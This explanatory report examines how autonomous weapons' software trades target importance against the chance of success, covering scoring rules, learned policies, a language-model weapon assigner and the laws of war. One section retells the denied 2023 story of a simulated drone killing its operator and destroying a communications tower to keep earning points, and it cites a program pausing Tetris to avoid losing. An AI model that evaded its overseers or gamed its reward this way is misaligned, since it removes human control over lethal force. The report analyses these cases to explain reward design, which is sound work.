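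Some form of reversal occurs in virtually every method for combining several factors, according to *Multi-Weight Ranking for Multi-Criteria Decision Making* (2023). *PEJWAK* (2026) describes a test in which even adding an option that was worse than every other option on all five factors stretched the scales and reversed the order of three pairs. In the same data, removing an option always changed at least one scale, but five of the removals left the order intact, so a designer who tries only a few cases could easily miss the problem.

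*PEJWAK* proves that fixed scales prevent this kind of reversal. If the software always divides value by 10 and urgency by 20, A scores 0.525 and B scores 0.575, whether or not C is there. But if the designer had expected urgencies of no more than 10 and divided by that, A would score 0.75 and B 0.70. The choice between A and B no longer depends on C, but it does depend on the scale fixed in advance. A weight of one half on urgency means something different on each scale, so a designer has to choose the weights and the scales together.

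### Other ways to combine the factors

Wang and Rangaiah's textbook chapter in *Multi-Criteria Decision-Making* (2025) describes the usual alternative to a weighted sum, a weighted product, which raises each factor to the power of its weight and multiplies the results. The score p^0.3 × I^0.7 is 0.39 for the launcher and 0.51 for the truck, so the truck ranks higher. A target with no chance of success scores zero.

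Importance still has the larger weight. If the chance of success falls to a tenth of its previous value, a target needs 2.7 times the importance to keep the same score, while an expected-value rule would require ten times. A weighted product is therefore a compromise, and it ranks targets by expected value only if the two weights are equal.

Wang and Rangaiah list rank reversal as a weakness of the weighted product too, but it can't happen with their own method of scaling. Dividing urgency by a higher maximum multiplies every target's score by the same number, so the order stays the same. In the example above, A stays ahead of B when C appears. The decision to attack can still change, because A's score drops from 0.82 to 0.58 and may fall below a threshold.

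A designer can instead keep the sum and require a minimum level for each factor. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), written for British civil servants, suggests this as a partial remedy for compensation. If the minimum chance of success is 30%, the software discards the launcher before calculating any score. The disadvantage is that an important target with an estimated chance of 31% may get a high score, while the same target at 29% gets none. The estimate is rarely accurate enough to distinguish the two. Above the minimum, the factors still compensate for one another.

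A strict priority order allows no compensation. The software compares the targets on the top-ranked factor and uses the next one only to break a tie. If importance comes first, the weapon chooses the launcher over the truck however small the chance of destroying it, so removing compensation can make long shots more common. If the chance of success comes first, the weapon chooses a truck with a 90% chance over a launcher with an 89% chance.

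Treating small differences as ties seems a sensible way to soften this, but it can send the software round in a circle. Suppose importance comes first and the software ignores differences of less than 0.1:

| | Importance | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0.80 | 20% |
| Y | 0.74 | 50% |
| Z | 0.68 | 80% |

Y beats X, because their importance is about equal and Y has the better chance of success. Z beats Y for the same reason. But X beats Z, because X is more important by 0.12, which is too large a difference to treat as equal. The weapon's choice would depend on which pair the software compared first.

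Outranking methods compare options in pairs, factor by factor, and were developed for decisions in which a strong result on one factor should not make up for a weak result on another. According to the Government Analysis Function, they produce only a ranking. A ranking could help a weapon choose between targets, but some target would always rank first, even if none should be attacked, so the weapon would need another rule for when to hold fire.

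The launcher and the truck show how far the methods differ:

| Method | Launcher (5%, 0.95) | Truck (90%, 0.4) | Launcher with no chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.665 |
| Plain product | 0.0475 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Weighted product | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Weighted sum with a 30% minimum chance | Discarded | 0.55 | Discarded |
| Importance first, then chance | First | Second | First |

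### Why designers still add

Wang and Rangaiah say the main advantages of sums are that they are simple and that anyone can see how much each factor contributed. Gillen's simulation recorded every term whenever a munition joined an attack. In one logged run, a munition joined an attack on a high-priority target after about 12 minutes, and another joined after nearly 15 because a penalty for an extra engaged munition had delayed it. An engineer could identify the cause of the delay from a single line of the log.

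Sums also take very little computing. Gillen expected the munitions to have minimal computing power on board, and he chose the simplest form of the rule. He suggested that later work try terms that combine factors, which would, for example, let the effect of priority depend on time.

Another advantage of adding the factors is that one bad reading has less effect on the score. If a faulty sensor reports a zero chance of success, multiplying the factors gives a score of zero whatever the others are, and an air defence system could ignore a real missile. But adding them can also lead a weapon to attack a launcher it has no chance of destroying, so it is an advantage only when the low reading is more likely to be wrong than right.

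Commanders can easily change tactics by changing the weights, as in the method of Starý and colleagues. It adds the chance of interception, the time to spare and the saving in cost, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in the "balanced" setting. It discards any interceptor that cannot reach the threat in time, but sets no minimum for the chance of interception.

Compensation can therefore favour a poor shot. Suppose one interceptor has a 30% chance of stopping a missile and gets 1, the full mark, for both time and cost. Another has an 80% chance and gets 0.4 for each. With the balanced weights, the first scores 0.65 and the second 0.60, so the software proposes the first, even though it will probably miss.

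In simulations by Starý and colleagues, the weighted sum produced more expected kills than the closest-threat rule. It also raised the average time to spare from 208 to 478 seconds and cut the cost per expected kill by about 9%. The total score rose by 29%, but this is weak evidence because the method chose shots to maximise that score. They describe their work as a proof of concept with generic data. Their comparison shows that a weighted sum can beat a crude rule, but they did not test it against a score that multiplies the chance of interception by the value of stopping each threat.

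British rules for public spending are stricter about such scores. Designing Buildings' *Multi criteria decision analysis* quotes Treasury guidance from 2020 that does not recognise simple weighting and scoring as a valid objective method. The guidance permits a more careful procedure in which an experienced facilitator helps people set each weight according to how far the factor can vary. Even then, officials may use the scores only to assess a long list of options, and must compare the costs and benefits of those that remain. By contrast, a weapon that attacks any target whose score passes the threshold uses the score to make the final choice.

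A designer who prefers sums can avoid their usual behaviour at low odds by adding the logarithms of the factors, each multiplied by its weight. This ranks targets exactly as a weighted product does. The system's log would still record what each factor contributed, but as the chance of success approached zero, its contribution would fall without limit, and no importance score on a fixed scale could make up for it.

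## When the weights are learned

In the rules discussed so far, people wrote down every weight, value and threshold, even if a computer then tuned them. A learned system can trade importance against the chance of success without an explicit weight for either. The trade-off may come from the scores that engineers trained a neural network to copy, from the points a simulator awarded during training, or from the wording of a request to a language model.

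### A network trained to copy threat scores

A neural network is a chain of simple calculations containing numbers that training adjusts until the outputs match a set of examples. Taşdemir and Atan (2026), in *Threat assessment model in air defense systems using Artificial Neural Networks*, trained one to rate the danger of approaching aircraft. They collected 223 targets with threat scores from 56 earlier studies, and described each target by 26 criteria such as distance, speed and altitude. The studies supplied only 1,552 of the 5,798 values this required, so the researchers estimated the other 4,246 from similar targets.

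They then calculated a second threat score for each target, a weighted sum of the criteria. Each criterion's weight is its share of all the uses of criteria they counted in earlier studies. Distance to the air-defence system accounts for 49 of the 368 uses, so its weight is 0.133. Whether the target has launched a missile accounts for 3, so its weight is 0.008. A missile launch is surely better evidence of an attack than that weight suggests, and earlier researchers may have left it out because they had no data on it.

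The score that the network had to reproduce combines the two:

training score = √(score from the literature × weighted sum)

A target with a score of 0.8 in the literature and a weighted sum of 0.5 gets 0.63. The researchers trained the network on 70% of the targets, used 10% to decide when to stop training, and tested it on the remaining 20%, or about 45 targets. On those, its outputs correlated at 0.96 with the training scores and had a mean squared error of 0.0025, or a typical error of about 0.05.

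This shows that the network can copy the score for targets from the same table. Half of the score is a formula applied to the same 26 numbers that the network receives, which makes it easier to copy. The researchers also filled gaps in the inputs partly by averaging over targets with similar threat scores, so some inputs already contained information about the answer.

High agreement between the network and the weighted sum can't show that the score is right. If the sum gives too little importance to a missile launch, a network that copies it perfectly will make the same mistake. The study didn't simulate any attacks or have a battery use the scores to decide what to shoot at. It compared the network's fit only with the fit that other researchers reported for their own networks, on other data.

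Even as a copy, the network may be too imprecise to rank similar targets. In five worked examples, a bomber scored 0.730, while three of the other aircraft scored 0.638, 0.632 and 0.628. The typical error is five times the gap between the highest and lowest of these three scores. Human judgements were also imprecise. When Taşdemir and Atan asked 38 experts to rank twenty types of target, the answers varied widely, and the researchers used averages and medians.

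One of the 26 criteria is how little the defender knows about the target. Missing information raises the threat score, so that the system does not overlook an aircraft it can barely detect. This is sensible for a list that an operator reads. In an autonomous weapon, the same criterion would push the software towards attacking the objects it has the least information about.

With a weighted sum, anyone can calculate how much extra speed makes up for a given distance. In the network, that trade-off depends on all the other inputs and on 281 adjustable numbers, if the ten units between input and output form a single layer. Taşdemir and Atan acknowledge this black-box weakness and write that they have not fully tested the network on noisy, incomplete data from real-time combat. They still suggest that air-defence systems could later use such scores to engage targets automatically.

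### How a reward sets the odds

In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions in a simulator, receives points called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. The designers write the reward, and training produces the attack rule in the form of a policy, a procedure that turns what the program observes into an action.

Suppose a simulated drone receives +10 for destroying a target and −1 if it is lost, and holding fire scores zero. If the drone is lost only when the attack fails, an attack with a chance of success p is worth, on average,

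10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1

This is positive when p is above 1/11, or about 9%. If the drone is lost whether or not it succeeds, the attack is worth 10p − 1, so the break-even probability is 10%. The designer may never have stated either figure.

| Reward for a kill | Reward for a lost weapon | Break-even if lost only on failure | Break-even if always lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| +10 | −1 | 9% | 10% |
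| +10 | −5 | 33% | 50% |
| +100 | −1 | 1% | 1% |

Other parts of the reward can change these figures. Designers sometimes subtract a little at every time step to make the program act quickly. Suppose these penalties would add up to 0.5 for a drone that holds fire until the simulation ends, while an attack ends it at once. If an attack always results in the loss of the drone, attacking is now better when 10p − 1 is above −0.5. The break-even probability therefore drops from 10% to 5%, even though the points for a kill and a lost drone are unchanged.

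Designers often choose the numbers in a reward function to make training work. *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* (2026) gives +1000 for victory, −1000 for defeat and zero otherwise. Rewards that come only at the end make training slow and unstable, so the paper adds rewards for good positioning and for avoiding missiles. It weights positioning at 0.4, and the outcome and missile avoidance at 0.3 each. Considering the outcome alone, a certain draw is worth the same as an even chance of victory or defeat. With −3000 for defeat, the policy would prefer the gamble only if its chance of victory were above 75%.

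Points for positioning can add up to as much as the points for winning. *DRG-MAPPO* (2026), another method for air combat, rewards individual kills, subtracts points for losses, and adds a bonus at every step that is largest when an aircraft points its nose at a nearby enemy. If the bonus were 0.1 per step and a kill earned 10, a hundred steps of following an enemy would be worth as much as destroying it.

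A reward can be easy to inspect. *BVR Sim* (2026), an air-combat simulator, adds up separately weighted terms for launching a missile, its outcome, survival and other factors, and engineers can display each one. But a trained policy follows its reward only approximately. If shots with a chance of success near 10% are rare in the simulator, the policy gets little practice with them, and it may attack at 3% or hold fire at 20%.

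### A policy for stopping a drone swarm

Palmas (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense*, tested a learned policy in a simulated defence of three zones worth 2, 5 and 10. Four weapons that must turn, aim and recharge defend against fifty drones. Each time a drone hits a zone, the reward falls by the drone's explosive power times the zone's value. If power counts as 1, 2 or 3, the worst impact lowers the reward fifteen times as much as the mildest.

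After 80 million training steps, Palmas compared the policy, across 500 simulated attacks, with a formula he had written by hand. The formula ranks drones by their explosive power, their distance from each zone, and the zones' size and value. The drones did an average of 52.1% of the possible damage with the formula and 40.7% with the learned policy.

Much of this substantial improvement may come from less time spent turning, so it doesn't show that the policy weighs importance better. The policy kept the weapons locked on a target 67% of the time, compared with 53% for the formula. It receives the weapons' angles and can infer the drones' speed from successive positions, whereas the formula includes neither speed nor where each weapon is pointing. A better formula might therefore have achieved some of the same gain.

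The reward includes no penalty for firing, and every object in the simulation is a hostile drone. At each step, the policy must choose a target drone for every weapon, so it cannot learn when to hold fire. A penalty for attacking false targets would have no effect, because the simulation contains none. Palmas lists decoys among the features to add later.

The zone values are also harder to change in a learned policy than in a written rule. The policy takes in data on the drones and the weapons but not on the value of each zone, which it learned only through the reward. If a commander decides that the zone worth 2 now matters most, someone can update the written rule by changing one number in its formula, but the learned policy will keep following the old priorities until someone retrains it.

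The discount factor, a training setting that makes later rewards count for less, implicitly sets another trade-off. Palmas set it to 0.998 per step, so damage a hundred steps away counts about 82% as much as immediate damage. He intends the policy to support a human operator's decisions, and leaves trials outside simulation to future work.

### The 2023 story of the drone and its operator

A well-known story about rewards describes an experiment that the US Air Force says never took place. In late May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London about training a drone in simulation to destroy surface-to-air missile sites. An operator sometimes told the drone not to attack, but "it got its points by killing that threat", as DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga* (2023) quotes Hamilton.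 In Hamilton's account, the drone therefore killed the operator. When its trainers began to deduct points for that, it destroyed the communication tower that the operator used to send orders.

After the story spread around the world, the society published a correction on 2 June. Hamilton said that he had misspoken and that the simulation was a thought experiment from outside the military. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) quotes him as saying, "We've never run that experiment". He added that nobody would need to run it to see that the outcome was plausible. An Air Force spokesperson also denied that the simulation had taken place. Full Fact could not independently verify which simulations the Air Force had run, but found no evidence for the original account. Nobody has established who devised the thought experiment.

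The story is therefore not evidence of what any drone has done, but it does illustrate how a scoring rule can reward disobedience. Suppose there are ten missile sites worth 10 points each, and the operator forbids attacks on three. Obeying earns 70 points, while killing the operator and attacking every site earns 100. A 50-point penalty for killing the operator lowers that score to 50, which is less than obeying earns, but destroying the tower instead still earns 100. If the drone received points only for attacks the operator had approved, it would gain nothing by killing the operator or destroying the tower.

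Training could produce this behaviour only if the simulator represented the operator and the tower as things the drone can destroy, and if destroying them stopped the orders. The behaviour is impossible in a simulator where the order to hold is just another input. The program would also have to try this often enough during training to learn that it increases the reward.

Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, who helped write the Pentagon's policies on autonomous weapons, told DefenseScoop that reinforcement learning does produce surprises, but that they rarely involve a program understanding its situation and turning on its controller. More often, the program follows the reward literally or finds a loophole in it. His example was a program that learned to pause Tetris just before the last brick fell, so that it never lost. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and former head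 of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, doubted that the drone story could have happened as Hamilton told it, and said that the Pentagon's review process would have caught the problem. The Tetris example seems a better guide than the drone story to what can go wrong with a weapon's reward. Dunkel's munitions had a similar loophole, since they could raise their score by hitting the same few targets again.

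### Asking a language model to assign weapons

A language model can do this task without scores to copy or a reward written for it. In *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making*, a paper from the German Aerospace Center, Autenrieb and Ostermann (2025) used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to assign interceptors to incoming targets. At intervals, their software sends the model distances, closing speeds, the time until each target arrives, threat levels and the priority of each defended site, all as text. The model returns a list assigning each interceptor one target.

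The paper emphasises that this works without predefined weights. But the instructions tell the model to "prefer" short distances and "prioritize" important sites, and they include priorities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. They don't specify how much extra distance a higher priority justifies. That depends on the model's training and could change with different wording or a new version of the model. The instructions also don't mention the chance of success, and they require every interceptor to have a target, so the model cannot hold one back.

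The researchers tested the method on one simulated battle, with ten interceptors, ten targets flying straight and three sites to defend. The interceptors stopped all ten targets. Autenrieb and Ostermann write that three conventional methods performed similarly, but give no figures for the comparison.

The test had as many interceptors as targets, so every target could be assigned one and the model barely had to weigh importance. The threat levels would not have affected the assignment in the conventional formula that the paper describes either, because each of the ten targets receives one interceptor and the threat levels add up to the same total in every possible assignment. A battle with six interceptors and ten targets would have been much more informative.

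The model may also have contributed little to the result. In the paper's procedure, a conventional algorithm makes the first assignment, and the model is instructed to keep the previous assignment unless a change is clearly better. A program that always returned the assignment unchanged might have done just as well. The software also falls back on a conventional method if the model's replies are repeatedly unusable.

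Autenrieb and Ostermann claim that the method is easier to interpret because the model can explain its choices. The explanation in their example reply is that the model has reassigned interceptors 4 and 8 to deal with the most serious threat, but the list of assignments above it is identical to the previous one. Although the example is only an illustration, it shows why an operator would have to check such an explanation against the assignments. Autenrieb and Ostermann call the work a proof of concept and report no tests outside simulation.

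### Weapons that keep learning

All three systems learn before use. Taşdemir and Atan call their model dynamic because its trained network recalculates the score when the sensor data change. A system with continual learning would also keep changing how it calculates the score after deployment. Ayeza Areej, writing in Homeland Security News Wire, points out that the autonomous attacks reported from Ukraine in 2026 did not involve continual learning.

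Her main concern is that a system is certified only as it was on the day it was tested. If the system later adapts to data from the battlefield and misidentifies a civilian vehicle, it could be hard to assign responsibility among the commander, the operator, the developer, the engineers who trained it and the authority that certified it. An opponent can also manipulate the data the system learns from.

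This can happen even if the system learns only its chance of success, as the ship in Keevers's model does. Suppose a weapon has a break-even probability of 10% and a record of 8 successes in 100 attacks, so it holds fire. The opponent then puts out five flimsy decoys, the weapon destroys them, and its software records five more attacks, all successful. The record is now 13 in 105, or 12%, so the weapon begins to attack real targets, even though its chance of success against them is still 8%. The target values and the break-even probability have not changed.

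The *Rolling text* (2025), a provisional draft by the UN group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons, would have states ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". It would also have them review modifications that significantly affect how a weapon selects targets. The draft does not define mission parameters. A list of permitted target types would presumably count. It is less clear whether an estimated chance of success would, even though a change in that estimate alone starts the attacks in the decoy example. According to Anews, the ICRC wants a binding treaty that prohibits unpredictable autonomous weapons, which might ban many systems that learn in use.

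### Can learned rules adapt where fixed weights fail?

Autenrieb and Ostermann call fixed weights brittle because weights that suit one scenario fail in another. Gillen's simulations support this view, since the weights he tuned for one battlefield brought little or no benefit on the others. A learned policy can use far more information about the situation than Gillen's four factors provide, and it can treat the same target differently as the battle changes. Palmas claims that his policy adapts to new flight paths, densities and layouts without retraining.

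His tests support only part of that claim. The drones' paths, speeds and targets varied from one attack to the next, but there were always fifty drones, and the zones and weapons never moved. The drones followed routes fixed in advance and did not react to the defence. None of the three learned systems has undergone a test like Gillen's in these papers, so the argument from adaptability is plausible but largely untested.

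A designer may be able to get much of the benefit of learning without hiding the trade-off. They could train a network to estimate only the chance that a weapon will hit a drone at a given speed and angle, and multiply that chance by a zone value that the commander has approved. This would probably lose some of the coordination that a fully learned policy can find among several weapons. But if the commander later decided that a different zone mattered most, someone could change its value without retraining the network.

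## What the laws of war allow to be traded off

A commander who approves the values assigned to defended zones decides what the software will protect first. The laws of war largely permit the commander to make that choice, but they restrict it much more when an attack may harm civilians. An attacker may weigh some of the quantities in an attack rule against each other, while others determine whether the object may be attacked at all.

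### The rules and who they bind

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Under the rule of distinction, attackers may aim only at combatants, civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. When in doubt, they must treat a person as a civilian and presume that a house, school or place of worship is not in military use. The rule of proportionality prohibits attacks expected to cause civilian harm that would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The rules on precautions require attackers to do what is feasible to verify their targets and reduce civilian harm.

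More than 170 states are parties to the Protocol, including Russia, Ukraine, China and Britain. The United States signed but never ratified it, and Israel, India, Pakistan, Iran and Turkey are not parties. Distinction, proportionality and precautions are also customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the Protocol. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that existing law applies to autonomous weapons, although no treaty deals with them specifically.

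The United States has long differed from the Protocol on how to treat people and objects whose status is in doubt. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* of 2015 denied that customary law contains a presumption of civilian status. A revision in July 2023 moved closer to the Protocol by telling commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. Britain accepted the Protocol's rule on persons with the reservation that it applies only where substantial doubt remains after the commander has assessed the available information.

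### Importance cannot make a target lawful

Under Article 52 of the Protocol, an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. An object that fails this test is a civilian object, however important it is to the attacker. Destroying a parliament's archive might do more to end a war than destroying ten tanks, but it would still be illegal.

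A weighted sum can lead a weapon to attack a civilian object because the object is important. Suppose the software scores each object on whether it is military, with a weight of 0.3, and on importance, with a weight of 0.7, and the weapon attacks anything that scores at least 0.6. A civilian object with an importance of 0.9 gets zero for the first factor but still scores 0.63, so the weapon attacks it. The law requires the software to discard the object before calculating a score.

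Recognising the type of object may not be enough to apply the test. A petrol station may be a military objective if it fuels army trucks, but not if it serves only commuters. Ukrainian officials say the drones in the Zaporizhzhia attack were trained to recognise propane tanks. Software trained this way detects the tanks but not who uses the fuel. A bridge can also stop being a military objective overnight if the enemy withdraws from the area, even though it looks the same to the camera.

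The harm term in an expected-value rule combines incidental harm with the risk of misidentifying the target, which the law treats separately. If a warhead aimed at a launcher may also injure people in the next building, the attacker may weigh that incidental harm against the military advantage. But if the "launcher" may be a bus, the attacker needs enough reason to believe that it is a launcher. If a designer assigns the same penalty to both kinds of harm, a high target value can offset a likely misidentification and lead the weapon to attack a bus.

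### How certain an attacker has to be

The Protocol does not define doubt as a percentage. In its 2003 judgment against Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general who commanded the forces besieging Sarajevo, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether someone with the attacker's information could reasonably have believed that the target was military. The answer depends on the evidence in each case, so a fixed confidence threshold in the software can only approximate this test.

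Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, argue that the certainty required depends on the situation. An attacker may reasonably accept more doubt about a suspected missile launcher that is about to fire than about a lone truck, because holding fire could lead to far more harm. On this view, a target's importance can indirectly affect distinction by changing how sure the attacker must be that the object is not, for example, a bus, though it can't make a bus lawful to attack.

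One objection is that the Protocol's presumption of civilian status doesn't mention a target's importance, and allowing more doubt for valuable targets puts civilians in the most danger when attackers are most eager to fire. But some variation in the certainty required seems unavoidable, because a crew with ten seconds to stop a missile can't gather as much evidence as one with an hour. A reasonable attacker might therefore accept less certainty in some cases, but not almost none.

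An expected-value rule has no such lower bound. Let q be the probability that the object is a real target, V the value of destroying it and H the harm of attacking a civilian object by mistake. If the weapon is certain to destroy whatever it attacks and its cost is negligible, the rule attacks when

qV > (1 − q)H

With H at 100, the weapon must be more than 50% sure of a target worth 100, about 9% sure of one worth 1,000, and about 1% sure of one worth 10,000. At 1%, it would attack 99 civilian objects for each real target. If 1% counted as a reasonable belief that an object is military, the presumption that objects are civilian would have no effect.

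### A comparison without an agreed unit

Proportionality is the rule most like a score, since it requires attackers to compare military advantage with incidental civilian harm. A larger advantage can justify more harm, but the law provides no scale for comparing, for example, a destroyed radar with three dead civilians.

A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the tribunal's prosecutor thought it unlikely that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would assign the same relative values to military advantage and civilian harm. It suggested using the judgement of a "reasonable military commander" as the standard. *Unreliable Protection?* (Statman et al., 2020) later presented hypothetical attacks to military officers and academic experts, and found substantial disagreement about how much civilian harm was acceptable. A designer who asks a panel of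 experts how much civilian harm a given military advantage justifies may therefore get conflicting answers.

Armies use numerical thresholds for expected civilian deaths. Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon targeting analyst, has said that during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, strikes expected to kill 30 or more civilians needed approval from the Defense Secretary or the president. The threshold determined who had to make the decision. A strike expected to kill fewer than 30 civilians could still be unlawful, because even one civilian death is excessive if the expected military advantage is trivial.

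Target value is also a poor substitute for military advantage. An attacker might value a target for its price, its prestige or the effect of its loss on enemy politics, none of which counts as a concrete and direct military advantage. The Red Cross's 1987 commentary on the Protocol says that the advantage should be substantial and relatively close in time. Using a cheaper drone also lowers the break-even probability but doesn't make the same civilian harm less excessive.

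### Does a low chance of success reduce the advantage?

Suppose a missile launcher is parked beside a block of flats. A commander rates the advantage of destroying it at 100. A drone has a 5% chance of destroying the launcher, and a 95% chance of injuring people in the flats whether or not it does. The commander rates that harm at 20 on the same scale, and considers harm excessive when it outweighs the advantage. This scale and this definition of "excessive" don't come from the law, but they make the problem easier to see.

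If the commander counts the launcher's full value, she compares an advantage of 100 with a harm of at most 20, and the attack passes at any chance of success above zero. If she multiplies each side by its probability, the 5% chance of success reduces the advantage to 5, the harm comes to 19, and the attack fails. It would need at least a 19% chance of success to pass.

The argument that the commander must discount the advantage has four steps:

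1. The attacker has to judge proportionality by what it expects before the attack.
2. The advantage that counts comes from the attack, and an attack that leaves the target unharmed usually brings none.
3. An unlikely advantage is worth less than a likely one of the same size.
4. The attacker must therefore reduce the advantage in proportion to the chance of success.

The first step follows from the words "expected" and "anticipated" in the Protocol and is not seriously disputed. The 1987 commentary supports the second step, since it says an attack offering only potential or indeterminate advantages is not legitimate. An attack meant to suppress a target is an exception, because it can achieve its aim even if it misses.

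Lawyers disagree about whether the law requires the third and fourth steps. The closest debate is about the harm side of the comparison. The *Tallinn Manual* (2013), a study of how the laws of war apply to cyber operations, reports that its experts disagreed about whether less certain civilian harm should count for less. A minority thought it should. The majority held that harm is either expected and counts in full, or speculative and doesn't count at all.

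If the majority's reasoning were applied to military advantage, the launcher would count at full value once the attacker reasonably anticipated destroying it. This fits the Protocol's wording, which refers to the advantage anticipated, not to an average over many attacks. Commanders also wouldn't have to claim to know whether a chance is 15% or 25%. Under the minority's reasoning, a 15% chance of destroying the launcher would be worth 15 points. This better fits the purpose of the comparison, because people in the flats would bear almost the same risk for much less military benefit.

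But even the majority's approach doesn't clearly allow the attack with a 5% chance. An attacker with those odds can hardly claim to anticipate success, so the advantage might count as speculative and be worth nothing. The two approaches differ more at intermediate odds. At 15%, discounting gives an advantage of 15 against a harm of 19, so the attack is not allowed. If 15% is enough for the attacker to anticipate success, the majority's approach gives 100 against 20, and the attack is allowed. Software that always counts the full target value, whatever the chance of success, follows neither approach.

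In August 1995, during the Croatian war, Croatian forces shelled the town of Knin. They fired twelve shells from about 25 kilometres away at an apartment building where they believed Milan Martić, the Croatian Serb leader, to be, with little chance of hitting him. In 2011, the judges at General Ante Gotovina's trial accepted that Martić was a lawful target but found the risk to civilians excessive. The appeals judges overturned Gotovina's convictions in 2012 by three votes to two. They criticised the proportionality finding because the trial judges had not concretely assessed the military advantage or made findings about the resulting casualties. The trial judgment is consistent with discounting a target's importance by the chance of hitting it, but neither judgment settles whether the law requires this.

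Discounting for probability also has a humanitarian disadvantage if attackers apply it to the harm as well as to the target's value. Suppose another target is worth 20, and an attack on it has a 90% chance of success and a 30% chance of causing harm rated at 50.

| Method | Launcher beside the flats | Second target |
|---|---|---|
| Count both sides in full | 100 against 20: passes | 20 against 50: fails |
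| Discount both sides | 5 against 19: fails | 18 against 15: passes |
| Discount only the advantage | 5 against 20: fails | 18 against 50: fails |

Discounting both the military advantage and the civilian harm rules out the first attack but permits the second, in which people face a 30% chance of serious harm. Discounting only the advantage rules out both attacks. This protects civilians best in these examples, but the Protocol's wording gives no obvious reason to treat advantage and harm differently, and a small risk to civilians might then be enough to prohibit an attack with a high chance of success.

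The case for discounting at least the advantage seems stronger than the case for counting it in full, because otherwise a drop in the chance of success from 90% to 10% would not affect the comparison. This doesn't mean the discount must be strictly proportional to the chance. A commander could rate the chance as slight, fair or good and still give an unlikely advantage less weight.

The chance of success matters less if civilians are harmed only when the attack succeeds. If the only danger to the flats is from fuel that explodes when the launcher is destroyed, a 5% chance of success reduces the expected advantage from 100 to 5 and the expected harm from 20 to 1. The advantage is still five times the harm, so the attack passes, as it would if success were certain.

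A commander may also be able to count a large salvo as one attack. When Britain ratified the Protocol, it stated that the advantage to be weighed is that of the attack "considered as a whole". If forty drones each have an independent 5% chance of destroying the launcher, together they have about an 87% chance. If each also causes an expected harm of 19, the total expected harm is 760, against an expected advantage of 87. Grouping the drones helps only if the harm grows more slowly than the chance of success, as it might if everyone fled after the first explosion.

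### Precautions add options that the score may lack

An attack can pass the proportionality test and still be unlawful because the attacker could have done more to avoid the harm. If another minute of observation is feasible and would show whether a truck carries missiles or furniture, a weapon that attacks at once because the truck's score is high enough has skipped a precaution. A rule that compares only attacking with holding fire leaves out the option of looking again.

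The Protocol also limits the choice between targets. When attacks on several military objectives would bring a similar advantage, the attacker must select the one expected to endanger civilians least. Suppose attacking either of two radars would open the same route for aircraft. One has a target value of 100 and an expected civilian harm of 10, while the other has a value of 95 and a harm of 2. If the chances of success are equal, a weapon whose score leaves out civilian harm will select the first radar. The law would probably require the second, since the advantages are similar despite the 5-point difference.

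Attackers must still cancel or suspend an attack after launch if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or that the civilian harm would be excessive. If a drone has no radio link, they can do this only through its sensors and software. If a school bus parks beside the target and the software doesn't recognise buses, the score won't reflect the increase in expected harm.

### Arkin's ethical governor

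The best-known attempt to encode these rules is the "ethical governor" of Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech. *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009) describes a prototype. The governor sits between the software that proposes an attack and the weapon that would carry it out, and can block the attack.

The governor first checks the proposed attack against constraints derived from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. Some prohibit attacks, for example near protected sites, and others oblige the weapon to attack particular targets. The attack can proceed only if it violates no prohibition and an obligation requires it. The governor then searches for a combination of weapon, aiming pattern and release position that is likely to destroy the target while minimising civilian harm. If every option would cause more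 harm than the target's military necessity permits, the governor withholds permission.

One simulated scenario is based on a 2006 incident in Afghanistan in which US forces held fire on a group of Taliban fighters at a funeral. The governor blocks the attack because the fighters are in a cemetery. In a weighted sum, the large number of fighters might have offset the location.

This design follows the structure of the law better than a single score does. But the simulation tested whether the governor applied the constraints it was given, which is much easier than telling whether a group on a hillside is a funeral party. If the recognition software labels mourners as fighters, the governor will use the wrong label.

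Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist and critic of autonomous weapons, has objected that the second stage solves only the "easy" proportionality problem, choosing the weapon and aim that cause the least harm. The hard problem is deciding whether the advantage justifies the remaining harm. In Arkin's design, people have to decide that beforehand by setting how much harm to allow at each level of military necessity. If they set the limit without regard to the chance of success, an attack with a 5% chance is allowed as much harm as one with a 95% chance, which leaves open whether the advantage should be discounted when success is unlikely.

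Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), in *"Out of the Loop"*, accepted that machines were unlikely to make robust assessments of military advantage on their own in the near future. They suggested that people could set conservative baseline values for particular kinds of target and adjust them to the circumstances. This might work for an attack on tanks in an empty desert over the next hour, but it is much less convincing when the weapon may search for a day in an area where the military advantage and the civilian population keep changing.

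### Does a person have to make the judgement?

In its observations introducing *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, an external report on decision-support systems, the ICRC says that people, not software, must determine whether expected civilian harm is excessive, and that they and their superiors remain responsible for that determination. Commanders may use computer estimates of blast damage or of a target's identity. But the ICRC considers it unlikely that someone who relies solely on one system's output has met the duty to assess the available information.

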